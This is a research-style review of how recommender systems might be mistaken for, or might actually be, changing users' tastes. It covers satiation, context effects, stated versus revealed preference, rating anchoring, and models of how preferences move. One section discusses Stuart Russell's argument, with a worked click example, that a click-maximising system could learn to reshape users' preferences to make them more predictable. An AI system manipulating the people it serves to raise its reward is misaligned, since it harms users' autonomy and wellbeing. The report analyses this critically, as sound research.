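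Repetition can also increase enjoyment. Redden describes people who expected to like an unfamiliar yogurt less after eating it daily for a week, but came to like it more. Ciulli, Lamberton and Meyer (2026), in *Worthy of Your Binge*, studied how complexity and emotional engagement give television shows a momentum that encourages binge viewing and makes audiences more satisfied. Viewing therefore does not necessarily drop after heavy use, at least for stories that build from one episode to the next.

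Such effects can appear quickly. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized experiment in which people read comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Sessions lasted less than 30 minutes. Two groups saw each series equally often but in a different order, and their average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points. Satiation is one possible reason, though a comic may also have seemed better or worse because of the ones just before it.

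### Boredom and return in listening records

Outside the laboratory, the most detailed evidence comes from music, which people often replay. Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, analyzed a year of listening by 957 users of Last.fm, a music service that records every song its users play. Kapoor estimated how likely people were to switch away from an artist, given how long they had been listening, and how likely they were to return, given how long they had been away. Kapoor then compared these estimates with the behavior of simulated listeners who never got bored.

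At first, real listeners stuck with an artist more than most simulated listeners did. The longer they listened, the more likely they became to leave. Many who left came back almost at once. For those who did not, the chance of returning was lower for a while and then rose, as satiation would predict. But even after long absences, they returned at a lower rate than most simulated listeners. Kapoor attributes this to people gradually dropping some artists. These records may therefore reflect both temporary boredom and lasting loss of interest.

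Kapoor also built a model in which a listener is either keen on a song, with short gaps between plays, or bored with it, with long gaps. It predicted the gaps better than simpler models without these two states. However, nobody asked the listeners whether they were bored, and someone who was busy for a month would also leave long gaps. *Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem of boredom in activity records.

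In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014) looked for satiation in repeated map clicks, check-ins at places, Wikipedia visits and YouTube views, including music videos, and reported no evidence of it. How recently someone had consumed an item was the strongest predictor of whether they would choose it again. These averages could still hide some satiation, because a recently played song is often one the listener especially likes at the moment, which would raise the repeat rate even if each play made the next slightly less appealing.

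A second reason for caution is that gaps between uses tend to grow before people give something up, which looks like mounting boredom. In *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) reproduced this pattern with a model that contains no boredom. They suggest that it may arise because researchers look back only from the point where someone stopped. Similarly, a study of only gamblers who went broke would find that they had been losing just before, even if the game was fair.

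People who stop listening to an artist may still be interested. *Before They Were Cool* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed Last.fm users who had repeatedly played an artist. In its comparison group, 29.1% of the fans who had played the artist in one six-month period did not do so in the next. But among fans who had already gone six months without playing the artist, 25.0% came back in the following six.

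Chen and colleagues focused mainly on 78 artists who suddenly gained new listeners without a new release, for example because a film had used one of their songs. More of these artists' lapsed fans came back (29.6%), and fewer of their active fans stopped listening (25.8%). If hearing an artist everywhere had made existing fans tired of them, more should have stopped. Some lapsed fans had probably just forgotten about the artist, since a reminder was apparently enough to bring them back.

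### How long a gap a test needs

To test whether a user is only tired of football, a platform could stop showing them football clips for a while and then bring them back. In the satiation model, the share of satiation left after n days off is γⁿ, which falls below 5% after five days if γ is 0.5 and after 29 days if γ is 0.9. Since nobody knows γ for football clips in advance, the platform could try gaps of several lengths on different users and see where the recovery levels off.

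Ordinary breaks are much too short for satiation to fade. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling, reports a median break of 3.4 hours between sessions of short videos. If satiation halves each day, about nine-tenths of it would remain after such a break. The user also has to take a break from similar items. Redden reports that people who tire of a food also tire somewhat of others with the same flavor or texture, so satiation with football clips might not fade much if the user switches to football podcasts.

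If the response rate levels off below where it started, satiation alone can't explain the decline. The user may have come to like football less, may have learned that recent matches are dull, or may have gone through hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to a better standard and enjoy the old one less. A longer gap makes it easier to rule out satiation but gives these other changes more time to happen. The platform should therefore also track a group of similar users who keep seeing football.

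If the user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 did so because they were tired of football, some of that viewing should return to football after a long enough rest. They should also begin to tire of cooking, since they now watch so much of it.

### Changes of setting

A context effect is a change in behavior caused by the situation in which a person chooses. A user may watch news clips on the bus in the morning and long recipe videos in the evening. They may also skip recipe videos on a phone, where the text is too small to read, but watch them on a television.

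Mood is internal to the user, but its effects, like those of a change in setting, can be mistaken for a change in preference. The user's choices should return to normal when the mood passes.

Some contexts last for weeks or come back every year. To exclude seasonal music such as Christmas songs, Chen and colleagues left out any artist who had a comparable surge a year earlier or later. A researcher with only one December of data could not have done this. Life events, such as a move or a long illness, follow no calendar, and the change in behavior may be their only trace in the log.

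The catalog changes too. If a streaming service loses the rights to its best baking show, its users will watch less baking whether or not they still like it. New releases increase consumption at first, and then it declines. Chen and colleagues compared artists at the same point after their latest album, because otherwise the normal decline in listening after a release would have looked like fans leaving.

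The account holder may not be the person watching. If a partner who cooks starts using the same account, the log will show one "user" whose interest in cooking has risen sharply, and the average of the two people's tastes may describe neither of them. One sign of a shared account is viewing that alternates between two steady patterns, such as football before dinner and cooking after it. But one person whose mood changes over the evening could produce the same pattern.

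AI agents that browse or shop for people make this harder. An agent looking for one good lasagna recipe might open thirty cooking videos, all of which would be logged as the user's activity. Kapoor faced a simpler version of this problem, since Last.fm histories include songs played by online radio and automatic playlists. Kapoor treated a song as automatic and excluded it if it began within about five seconds of the previous song ending. This rule probably also removed albums that people chose to play straight through. An agent can pause between actions, so timing alone may not reveal it, and platforms would need agents to identify themselves.

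### How a changed mix of sessions looks like a changed taste

Suppose a user opens a video app eight times a week, and the system serves ten cooking videos each time. On weekdays the user is in a hurry and watches one of the ten. On weekends they have time to cook and watch five. Then a new job leaves them less free time during the week, and most of their sessions move to the weekend.

| | Sessions before | Sessions after | Watched per session | Watched before | Watched after |
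|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 6 | 2 | 1 of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Weekend | 2 | 6 | 5 of 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 8 | 8 | | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The response rate doubles from 20% to 40%, as in the original cooking example, although the user behaves as before in each setting. The system also serves the same number of cooking videos, so checking exposure would not explain the increase.

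The total can even move in the opposite direction to the user's interest. If the user also became less keen on cooking, and now watched 5% of the cooking videos on weekdays and 45% at weekends, they would watch 1 + 27 = 28 of the 80, or 35%. Their overall watch rate would be much higher than before, even though their interest had fallen in both settings.

A change in the mix of people can also look like a change in preference. After the surges that Chen and colleagues studied, early fans became less likely to quit, but the average number of plays per listener fell by 9% relative to similar artists. The audience presumably now included more people who listened only a little. Someone who looked only at the average might have concluded that fans were losing interest.

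The remedy is to compare weekday sessions with each other and weekend sessions with each other. This works only for settings that the log records. A user might also spend more time on the app at weekends because they have come to love cooking, in which case a change in taste would have caused the change in the mix of weekday and weekend sessions.

### What machine-learning papers call a preference shift

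Researchers who build recommenders often use "preference shift" for changes of all these kinds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), who propose a method called Causal Disentangled Recommendation, are a clear example. They divide each user's history into periods and assume that preferences are roughly stable within each. Their model of what causes the user's actions has the form

unobserved circumstances → preferences → interactions

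Preferences also carry over from one period to the next. The circumstances include facts about the user, such as becoming pregnant, and outside events, such as a big news story. The model has no direct arrow from circumstances to interactions, so circumstances can affect what people click only by changing their preferences. If everyone clicks on election news in the week of an election, then in the model this counts as a change in their preferences.

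Wang and colleagues show that the categories of books people interact with on Amazon become less similar over time, which they present as evidence that behavior shifts. But behavior can shift without a change in preference. Someone who has read three guides to pregnancy has little use for a fourth, and someone who buys a textbook in September may have liked textbooks just as much in August. To keep the model simple, Wang and colleagues also leave out any effect of past interactions on later preferences, so it does not explicitly represent habit or satiation. It also does not separately represent which items the recommender showed.

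This is fine if the aim is to predict what people will click next. The method predicted later behavior better than rival methods on three datasets, and a recommender can make good use of the fact that a user is pregnant without determining whether her tastes have changed. The problem comes when someone cites such work as evidence that tastes are unstable or that recommenders change them. Liu and colleagues likewise describe the difference in comics ratings as evidence that preferences evolve within half an hour. In this report's terms, they showed the weaker claim that the order of recommendations affects the user's internal state.

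### When a new context is permanent

Some changes of context are permanent. A new parent might give up two-hour thrillers for twenty-minute comedies and start watching videos about getting babies to sleep. The comedies fit the time available, and the sleep videos help the parent get a night's rest, which they may value just as much as before. If a grandparent takes the baby for a weekend and the parent goes straight back to thrillers, they still like thrillers.

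With a whole evening to spare on the free weekend, the parent might instead find that they can no longer enjoy thrillers about missing children, which they used to love. Time pressure can't explain that. If the aversion persists wherever they are and whoever they are with, it is a change of taste.

How long a new context lasts does not show whether a person's preferences have changed. Someone who gets up early for ten years might still love late films. But a long-lasting context can also create a taste. A father who watches animated films with his daughter for years may go on watching them after she leaves home. His original reason is gone, so he has either come to like the films or formed a habit.

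Cases are hardest when nobody can restore the old context, even for a weekend. A new parent still worries about their child when the baby is at the grandparents' house. If we called that worry "context", we could never observe the parent's tastes without it, and any change could count as a change of context. It seems better to treat such a lasting concern as part of the person, and to say their taste has changed if they now value the experience itself differently. The recommender would not have caused that change. To measure the feed's influence, a researcher would have to compare this parent with other new parents who had a different feed, rather than with the same parent a year earlier.

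## Revealed and stated preference measures

A new parent who has stopped watching thrillers could tell a researcher whether they still like the genre. Their answer would be a stated preference, which is one that a person reports, for instance in a rating or a survey, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. The two often conflict, as when someone watches cooking videos for an hour every night but says they would rather watch fewer. Either measure can also change while the person's tastes stay the same.

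### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Which item the person opened | They had seen only the title and thumbnail |
| Watch time | How long the item played | They may have been doing something else |
| Rating | How much they say they liked the item | People use the scale differently, and few rate what they watch |
| Survey about one item | Whether they say they want more like it | They may give the answer that sounds best |
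| Willingness to pay | How much money they would give up for it | Richer people can offer more for the same enjoyment |
| Self-set limit | How much use they plan to allow themselves | Some people who want to cut back never set one |
| Later regret | Whether they wish they had chosen differently | They may misremember, or judge by how the evening turned out |

People click on an item before they experience it and rate it afterward, so a video with a misleading thumbnail can get many clicks and poor ratings from the same people.

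Willingness to pay and self-set limits are hard to classify as stated or revealed preferences. Willingness to pay is stated when a survey asks people to imagine a price, but revealed when researchers offer real money and people have to choose. Setting a time limit is also a choice, but it concerns what the person will be able to do later. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment kept limits that nobody paid them to set, so their complaints about using their phones too much were probably sincere.

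### When a choice reveals a preference

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argue that recommender designers have come to rely mainly on behavior, and often ignore what users say when it disagrees with what they do. Behavior is good evidence of preference under certain conditions, but a feed can break each of them:

- **The person compares the options.** Someone who picks one of two films from a menu has shown which they prefer. A full-screen feed offers one video at a time, so a user who keeps watching has only shown that they prefer it to stopping, or to whatever they guess will come next.
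- **They know what they are choosing.** A click depends on what the user expects from the thumbnail, and the thumbnail may be misleading.
- **They actually choose.** If the next video starts by itself, watch time grows even when the user has put the phone down.
- **The choice is only about the item.** A user may like a friend's post out of politeness, or skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want the system to send more of the same.
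- **They would still want it on reflection.** People sometimes do things in the moment that they would rather not do.

Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt said that Netflix's key metric, whether users watch, could not distinguish between users who get value from the service and users who are addicted to it.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a user who consumes content they may not want to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

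Their model splits the user into an impulsive side, system 1, and a side that thinks ahead, system 2. It works as follows:

1. The user watches items one after another. As long as system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average.
2. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.
3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
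4. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and then the user goes straight on to the next one. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 does not want more.
5. System 2 takes all of this into account when deciding whether to open the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after foods that leave people wanting one more bite.

System 2 stays interested for an average of 1 / (1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p / (1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. For a user who opens the app, this gives

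average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Say that v is 2 and W is 1. The platform can lengthen sessions by holding system 2's interest for longer, as with salad, or by making the content more moreish, as with chips:

| | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More like salad | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
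| More like chips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Sessions become about twice as long in both cases, but the user gets twice as much value from the salad and almost none from the chips. The platform could not tell from session length alone which change it had made.

If only p rises, sessions get longer until their value reaches zero, which happens at 20 items in this example. Past that point, system 2 chooses not to open the app, and the user quits. The platform would see engagement grow steadily and then suddenly lose the user.

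Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The value to the user then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when sessions average about 12 items. After that, value falls as sessions get longer, so engagement is no longer a good guide to it. The longest sessions, of nearly 30 items, again leave the user with nothing.

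Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it treats time spent as a sign of happiness. A platform that also wanted to sell more advertising would have another reason to raise p.

The model shows how engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also treats system 2's view as what the person really wants. But someone's plan to watch only documentaries may reflect the kind of person they think they ought to be, and they may truly enjoy the football clips they end up watching. The model also gives no value to items watched after system 2 loses interest, though a real user may get some pleasure from them.

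The user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 may be watching more because the system found videos that are harder to stop watching, even though the user gets no more out of each one. This differs from a habit because p does not depend on past viewing, so the same videos could keep a new user watching just as long.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave users tweets they said they wanted.

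The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

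The table compares the tweets the algorithm chose with the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers typically vary.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Political hostility expressed in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

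Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly on politics.

I think the evidence for this gap is good but indirect. The audit did not record whether participants engaged more with the political tweets they said they didn't want. The evidence on time spent comes from other users and covers whole feeds, so the extra time could have gone mostly to non-political tweets. Survey participants also judged about twenty tweets one by one, which may have made them more critical than they would be while scrolling.

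In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed for each person from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less partisan than the algorithm's feed and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety.

Ranking tweets by stated preference made the timeline less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. This ranking could therefore show people fewer opposing views. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

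A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, including civil tweets from the other side, which this small pool may have lacked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed may also have included posts from accounts that people had found through the algorithm, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

Newer experiments have tried other alternatives to engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared their usual Twitter ranking with one based on a value they had said was important to them, and had to pick the feed with more content reflecting that value. This tests whether people notice the new ranking, but not whether they prefer it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom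 and usefulness. The settings people kept would be another measure of what they want.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was much larger, with 9,386 users and five alternative rankings. But its designers aimed mainly to reduce political polarization, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a platform ranked posts by what users say about them.

### When ratings change but tastes do not

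People who see a number before they make a judgment tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied this in three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programs, examining how a system's predictions affect people's preferences at the time of consumption. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues call the influence of online recommendations on consumers' ratings significant and look for ways to display ratings that would reduce the bias.

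Suppose a viewer enjoys a program at 3 out of 5 in both January and June, and the prediction a site displays pulls her rating a fifth of the way toward it. In January the site displays a 2 and she rates the program 2.8. In June it displays a 4.5 and she rates the program 3.3. Her rating has risen by half a point, although she enjoyed the program equally both times. If the site then checks its predictions against her ratings, the predictions will look more accurate than they are.

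The displayed number might instead have changed how much she enjoyed the program. A researcher could ask her again a week later with no rating shown. If the difference disappeared, the number had probably affected only her answer or her enjoyment that day, not her taste.

Ratings can also shift across a whole site. In 2009, Yehuda Koren pointed out that the average rating on Netflix had jumped suddenly in early 2004. So many people's tastes are unlikely to have changed at once. Better recommendations could have led people to films they enjoyed more. A change in how the site presented the stars could have altered their ratings without affecting their enjoyment. Someone who saw only the average might mistake either for a change in taste.

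A person may also come to use a rating scale differently even if the site stays the same. Researchers who survey patients about their health call this response shift. For example, a user might rate an ordinary cooking video 4 in January because it is among the best she has seen. By June she has watched hundreds of better ones, and she gives the same video a 3. She may enjoy it just as much but now reserve 4 for better videos.

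To check for this, a researcher could ask her in June what rating she would now give to the enjoyment she had in January. If she says 3, the scale has probably shifted. But she may not remember January well, and what people like now can influence their memories of what they used to like. The researcher could also ask her which of two videos she prefers, since her answer does not depend on what a 4 means. If she has only become stricter with all videos, she should still prefer the same one.

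Even when people rank items, their answers vary from one occasion to the next. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, had 40 students rank 15 art prints twice in one session. The two rankings were similar (average correlation 0.86), but no student repeated theirs exactly. Almost a quarter reversed the order of the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. A few students may have changed their minds, but much of the difference was probably random variation in how they answered.

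### The free-choice artifact

Random variation can also make it look as though choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm began a long line of experiments in which people rate or rank several items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their choices. They thought changing them relieved cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as liking something one has just rejected.

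Chen and Risen pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change, as long as ratings are noisy and choices depend at least partly on what people like.

Take an invented viewer whose true liking for any film is either 6 or 8, with equal chances. Each time she rates a film, her rating is randomly 1 point too high or 1 point too low. She rates films A and B both at 7, so each could be a 6 that she overrated or an 8 that she underrated. She then chooses the one she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. The four possible cases are equally likely:

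| True liking for A and B | Chosen film | Rejected film |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When she rates the films again, her errors average out to zero. The chosen film therefore rises from 7 to 7.5 on average, and the rejected film falls to 6.5, even though she likes both as much as before. Her choice gave us information that wasn't in her first ratings.

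Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated free-choice experiments with 80 items and ten simulated people whose preferences were fixed. Over 10,000 runs, chosen items ended up with higher average ratings than rejected ones. The gap was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, which dissonance theory also predicts. Comparing difficult and easy choices, as many experiments had done, therefore can't show whether preferences changed.

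To separate the effect of making a choice on preferences from what the choice reveals about them, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank the art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking. Half made this choice before the second ranking. The other half made it afterward, so it could not have influenced their second ranking.

The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it. This difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students made one such choice and expected to take home the print they picked. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a nearly statistically significant difference (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

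Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences always produce spreading under their assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the proof is wrong when the first two ratings differ (*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, 2015). Someone who rates A well above B has probably overrated A or underrated B a little, so the gap should shrink at the next rating even if the person makes no choice in between. This shrinkage can outweigh the spreading artifact and bring the ratings closer together.

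Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that when the first ratings are equal, as in the film example, the artifact appears under a few mild assumptions. They agree that the original method can't establish that preferences changed. But since fixed preferences should sometimes produce the opposite pattern, they think decades of positive results probably reflect a real effect, though researchers often overestimated it.

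*How Prevalent is Post-Decision Dissonance?* (Holden, 2009) examined the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds. In the original study, each child chose one sticker (A) over another (B) that they had rated equally. The child then chose between B and a third sticker with the same rating (C). Children took C 63% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting B had made them like it less.

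But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three stickers as ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes ahead of B in two of these three orders. If the orders are equally likely, children with fixed tastes would take C over B about 67% of the time, so the 63% is not evidence that their tastes changed.

Holden repeated the experiment with 43 children aged four and five in Oslo. Before each choice, the experimenter asked whether the child liked one sticker better or liked both equally. Children took C in 64.6% of the 223 cases where they had a preference both times, close to the 66.7% expected if tastes are fixed.

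In another 86 cases, the child said they liked A and B equally. Taking A then gives no information about their tastes, so they should take C half the time if choosing doesn't change tastes. They took it 60.5% of the time (p = 0.052), which could be a small effect of choosing. But some children may have said "equally" when they slightly preferred one sticker, in which case fixed tastes would also predict a figure above 50%.

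More recent evidence suggests that choosing does change preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies designed to avoid the artifact, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that the effect came from journals publishing only positive results.

Suppose a recommender's users rate how much they expect to enjoy some films, add one of two equally rated films to a watchlist, and later rate both again before watching either. The chosen film's rating should tend to rise even if neither the choice nor the feed changed anyone's preferences. To estimate how much of the rise is this artifact, a researcher could have a random half of the users give both ratings before they choose.

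### What follows when the measures disagree

Platforms can collect behavioral data in huge quantities without interrupting anyone, and it predicts what people will do next. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite Xavier Amatriain, who said, based on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioral signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones. People may also not know what they want until they see it, or may say they want serious documentaries because it sounds good.

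The case for asking users what they want is strongest when they want something different from what they do now. Past clicks are a poor guide to the preferences of someone who is trying to eat better, use less energy or broaden their taste in films. Ekstrand and Willemsen also argue that listening to users is worthwhile in itself, because a system that only observes them lets them only accept or reject what it offers.

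When users say one thing and do another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. Users may not understand their own desires, in which case a system should follow their behavior. Or they may be unhappy with their behavior and want to change it, in which case following it makes matters worse. A self-set limit can help tell these apart. If a user limits their cooking videos to ten minutes a day and keeps the limit for months, they probably meant it when they said they watched too many. If they drop the limit after two days, they may have preferred the videos all along, but they may also have given in to temptation.

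The two measures may also not conflict. Someone can enjoy each cooking video and still think 24 a day is too many. A survey about a single video measures whether the person thought that video was good, while regret may be about the whole evening. A researcher should check that both measures concern the same thing before deciding which to believe.

Ideally, a researcher would have asked the user who now watches 24 cooking videos a day how worthwhile the same few videos seemed before and after the increase, with no ratings on display. If the user watches more but says the videos are no more worthwhile than before, a habit, a feed that is harder to stop watching, or a change of setting becomes more likely than a change of taste. If a user says the videos are more worthwhile but doesn't watch more of them, the user may have started using the scale differently, or may like the videos more but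 have less time to watch.

If both revealed and stated measures of a preference have risen, a change of taste is more plausible. But the two measures are not independent, because people with strong habits may infer what they like from what they do.

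## Changes in taste: models and evidence

The best-known claim that recommenders change what people want comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell considers a social media system built to get as many clicks as possible. He argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just to find items the user already likes to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

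### How a predictable user could be worth more

Suppose a user is in the mood for football on half of all days and for cooking on the other half, and the system can't tell which day is which. The user watches 60% of videos that fit the day's mood and 10% of the others, so they watch 35% on average whichever topic the system serves. If the user came to want cooking every day, the system could serve only cooking, and the rate would rise to 60%. The user would enjoy a cooking video no more than they used to on a cooking day, but every video would now fit their mood. Predictability alone doesn't produce a high watch rate, since a user who skips every video is also perfectly predictable.

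The system may also have to give up clicks now to get more later. Say that one video has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged, so each of the next ten videos also has a 10% chance. A second video has only an 8% chance, but it shifts the user's tastes so that each of the next ten has a 12% chance. The expected number of clicks is

first video: 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.10

second video: 0.08 + 10 × 0.12 = 1.28

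A system trained only to get the next click would recommend the first video, while one trained to get later clicks as well might learn to recommend the second.

In the online forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change users' preferences, but doubted that this was already happening. Making someone more predictable seems difficult, so zdgroff expected any gain from it to be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they would already click on. A system can also get more clicks without changing what anyone wants, for instance by introducing a user to a channel whose later videos they will also watch.

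The replies contained little evidence for Russell's claim. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, to manage its notifications. The commenter could not tell whether the system needed to plan ahead. Another cited stories of people whose politics had changed after they watched a lot of partisan news.

One commenter offered a simpler explanation than Russell's: people click on extreme political content, so a system trained on clicks shows it to them, and some of them become more extreme as a side effect. Users may change in the same way under both explanations, but in Russell's, the change helps explain why training produced that system. The commenter suggested asking whether training would have produced the same feed even if extreme content made nobody more predictable, and guessed that it would.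 If Russell is right, systems that plan further ahead should change their users more, which the simpler explanation gives no reason to expect.

zdgroff proposed letting one group use a recommender while another did not, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. As zdgroff acknowledged, the first group might also have become more predictable because of what it had learned.

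### Three models of how tastes move

Neither explanation specifies how seeing something changes a person's taste for it. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) wrote three effects from psychology as mathematical rules. In all three, π is a list of numbers describing the user's taste for each feature a video can have, and v is the matching list for the video shown. The user's rating is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in π and v, plus random variation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast tastes change.

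The first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule is

new π = π + γ(v − π)

so each video moves the user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way toward itself, whether or not the user enjoyed it. Consider a single feature, sport, and a user with a mild dislike of it, at −0.2. Every sports video has a value of 1, and γ is 0.1. The first sports video moves the user's taste to −0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = −0.08, and after ten it has reached 0.58.

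Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products. Each extra showing raised their rating of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when something drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Much of the other research uses meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, and it is unclear how well those results apply to videos.

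The second effect is operant conditioning, in which people and animals do more of what has brought them something good. Here the size and direction of the change depend on surprise, s:

s = arctan(rating − average of past ratings)

new π = π + γ|s|(sign(s) × v − π)

Recent ratings count for more in the average, and the arctan function limits the effect of very large surprises. The user's tastes move toward the video if it is better than expected and toward its opposite, −v, if it is worse. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make users turn away from pleasant surprises, contrary to the paper's description.)

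Suppose the same user, whose taste for sport is still −0.2, has given the things they watched an average rating of −0.6. The sports video is a pleasant surprise, so s is 0.38 and their taste for sport rises to about −0.15. If their past ratings averaged 0.5, the same video is a disappointment, so s is −0.61 and their taste falls to about −0.25.

This model of taste is less secure than the first. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that research on conditioning is about behavior, and that applying it to preferences takes an extra assumption. For example, a rat may press a bar more often to get food without coming to like pressing it.

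The third effect is hedonic adaptation, in which people's satisfaction returns to its usual level after a change. The rule is

new π = π + γ(baseline − π)

where the baseline is a fixed set of tastes. If sports videos had raised the user's taste to 0.58 and the baseline was −0.2, the first step back would take it to about 0.50. What the system shows makes no difference to this movement. In the experiments behind the model, students liked a sticker 4.5 points less on a 100-point scale after three days, and listeners liked a song 15 points less after a minute than after ten seconds. The second result might be satiation, in which case a rest would restore the enjoyment.

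The effects can also act together. With a rate of 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, a user who saw nothing but sports videos would settle where the two pulls cancel out:

(0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.2)) / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.89

Adaptation barely limits the shift in this case, but it would bring the user back toward −0.2 if the sports videos stopped. The new taste would therefore last only as long as the exposure.

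These rules treat showing a video and watching it as the same event, but the difference matters for the user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24. If mere exposure caused the increase, even the cooking videos they scrolled past should have made them fonder of cooking, whereas a habit would grow only from the ones they watched.

### What the models predict

Curmei and colleagues simulated users who followed these rules while a recommender estimated their tastes from their ratings. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating eventually showed one item repeatedly, and the user's tastes converged on it. When the recommender showed more varied items, the user's tastes kept shifting across the range of content. Ratings stayed fairly steady even as the content changed, because the user's tastes kept moving toward whatever the recommender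 showed.

Operant conditioning produced cycles instead:

1. The system finds something the user likes. It is a pleasant surprise, so the user's tastes move toward it.
2. The system shows more of the same, and the user's ratings rise. So do their expectations.
3. Once expectations have caught up, a slightly disappointing video pushes the user's tastes back sharply.
4. Expectations fall more slowly than enjoyment, so each further video disappoints, until the user hardly cares about anything.
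5. Expectations eventually drop far enough for something to be a pleasant surprise, and the cycle starts again.

Hedonic adaptation alone returned the user's tastes to the baseline, whatever the system recommended. Combined with either of the other effects, it kept the user's tastes closer to the baseline, but they still wandered or cycled.

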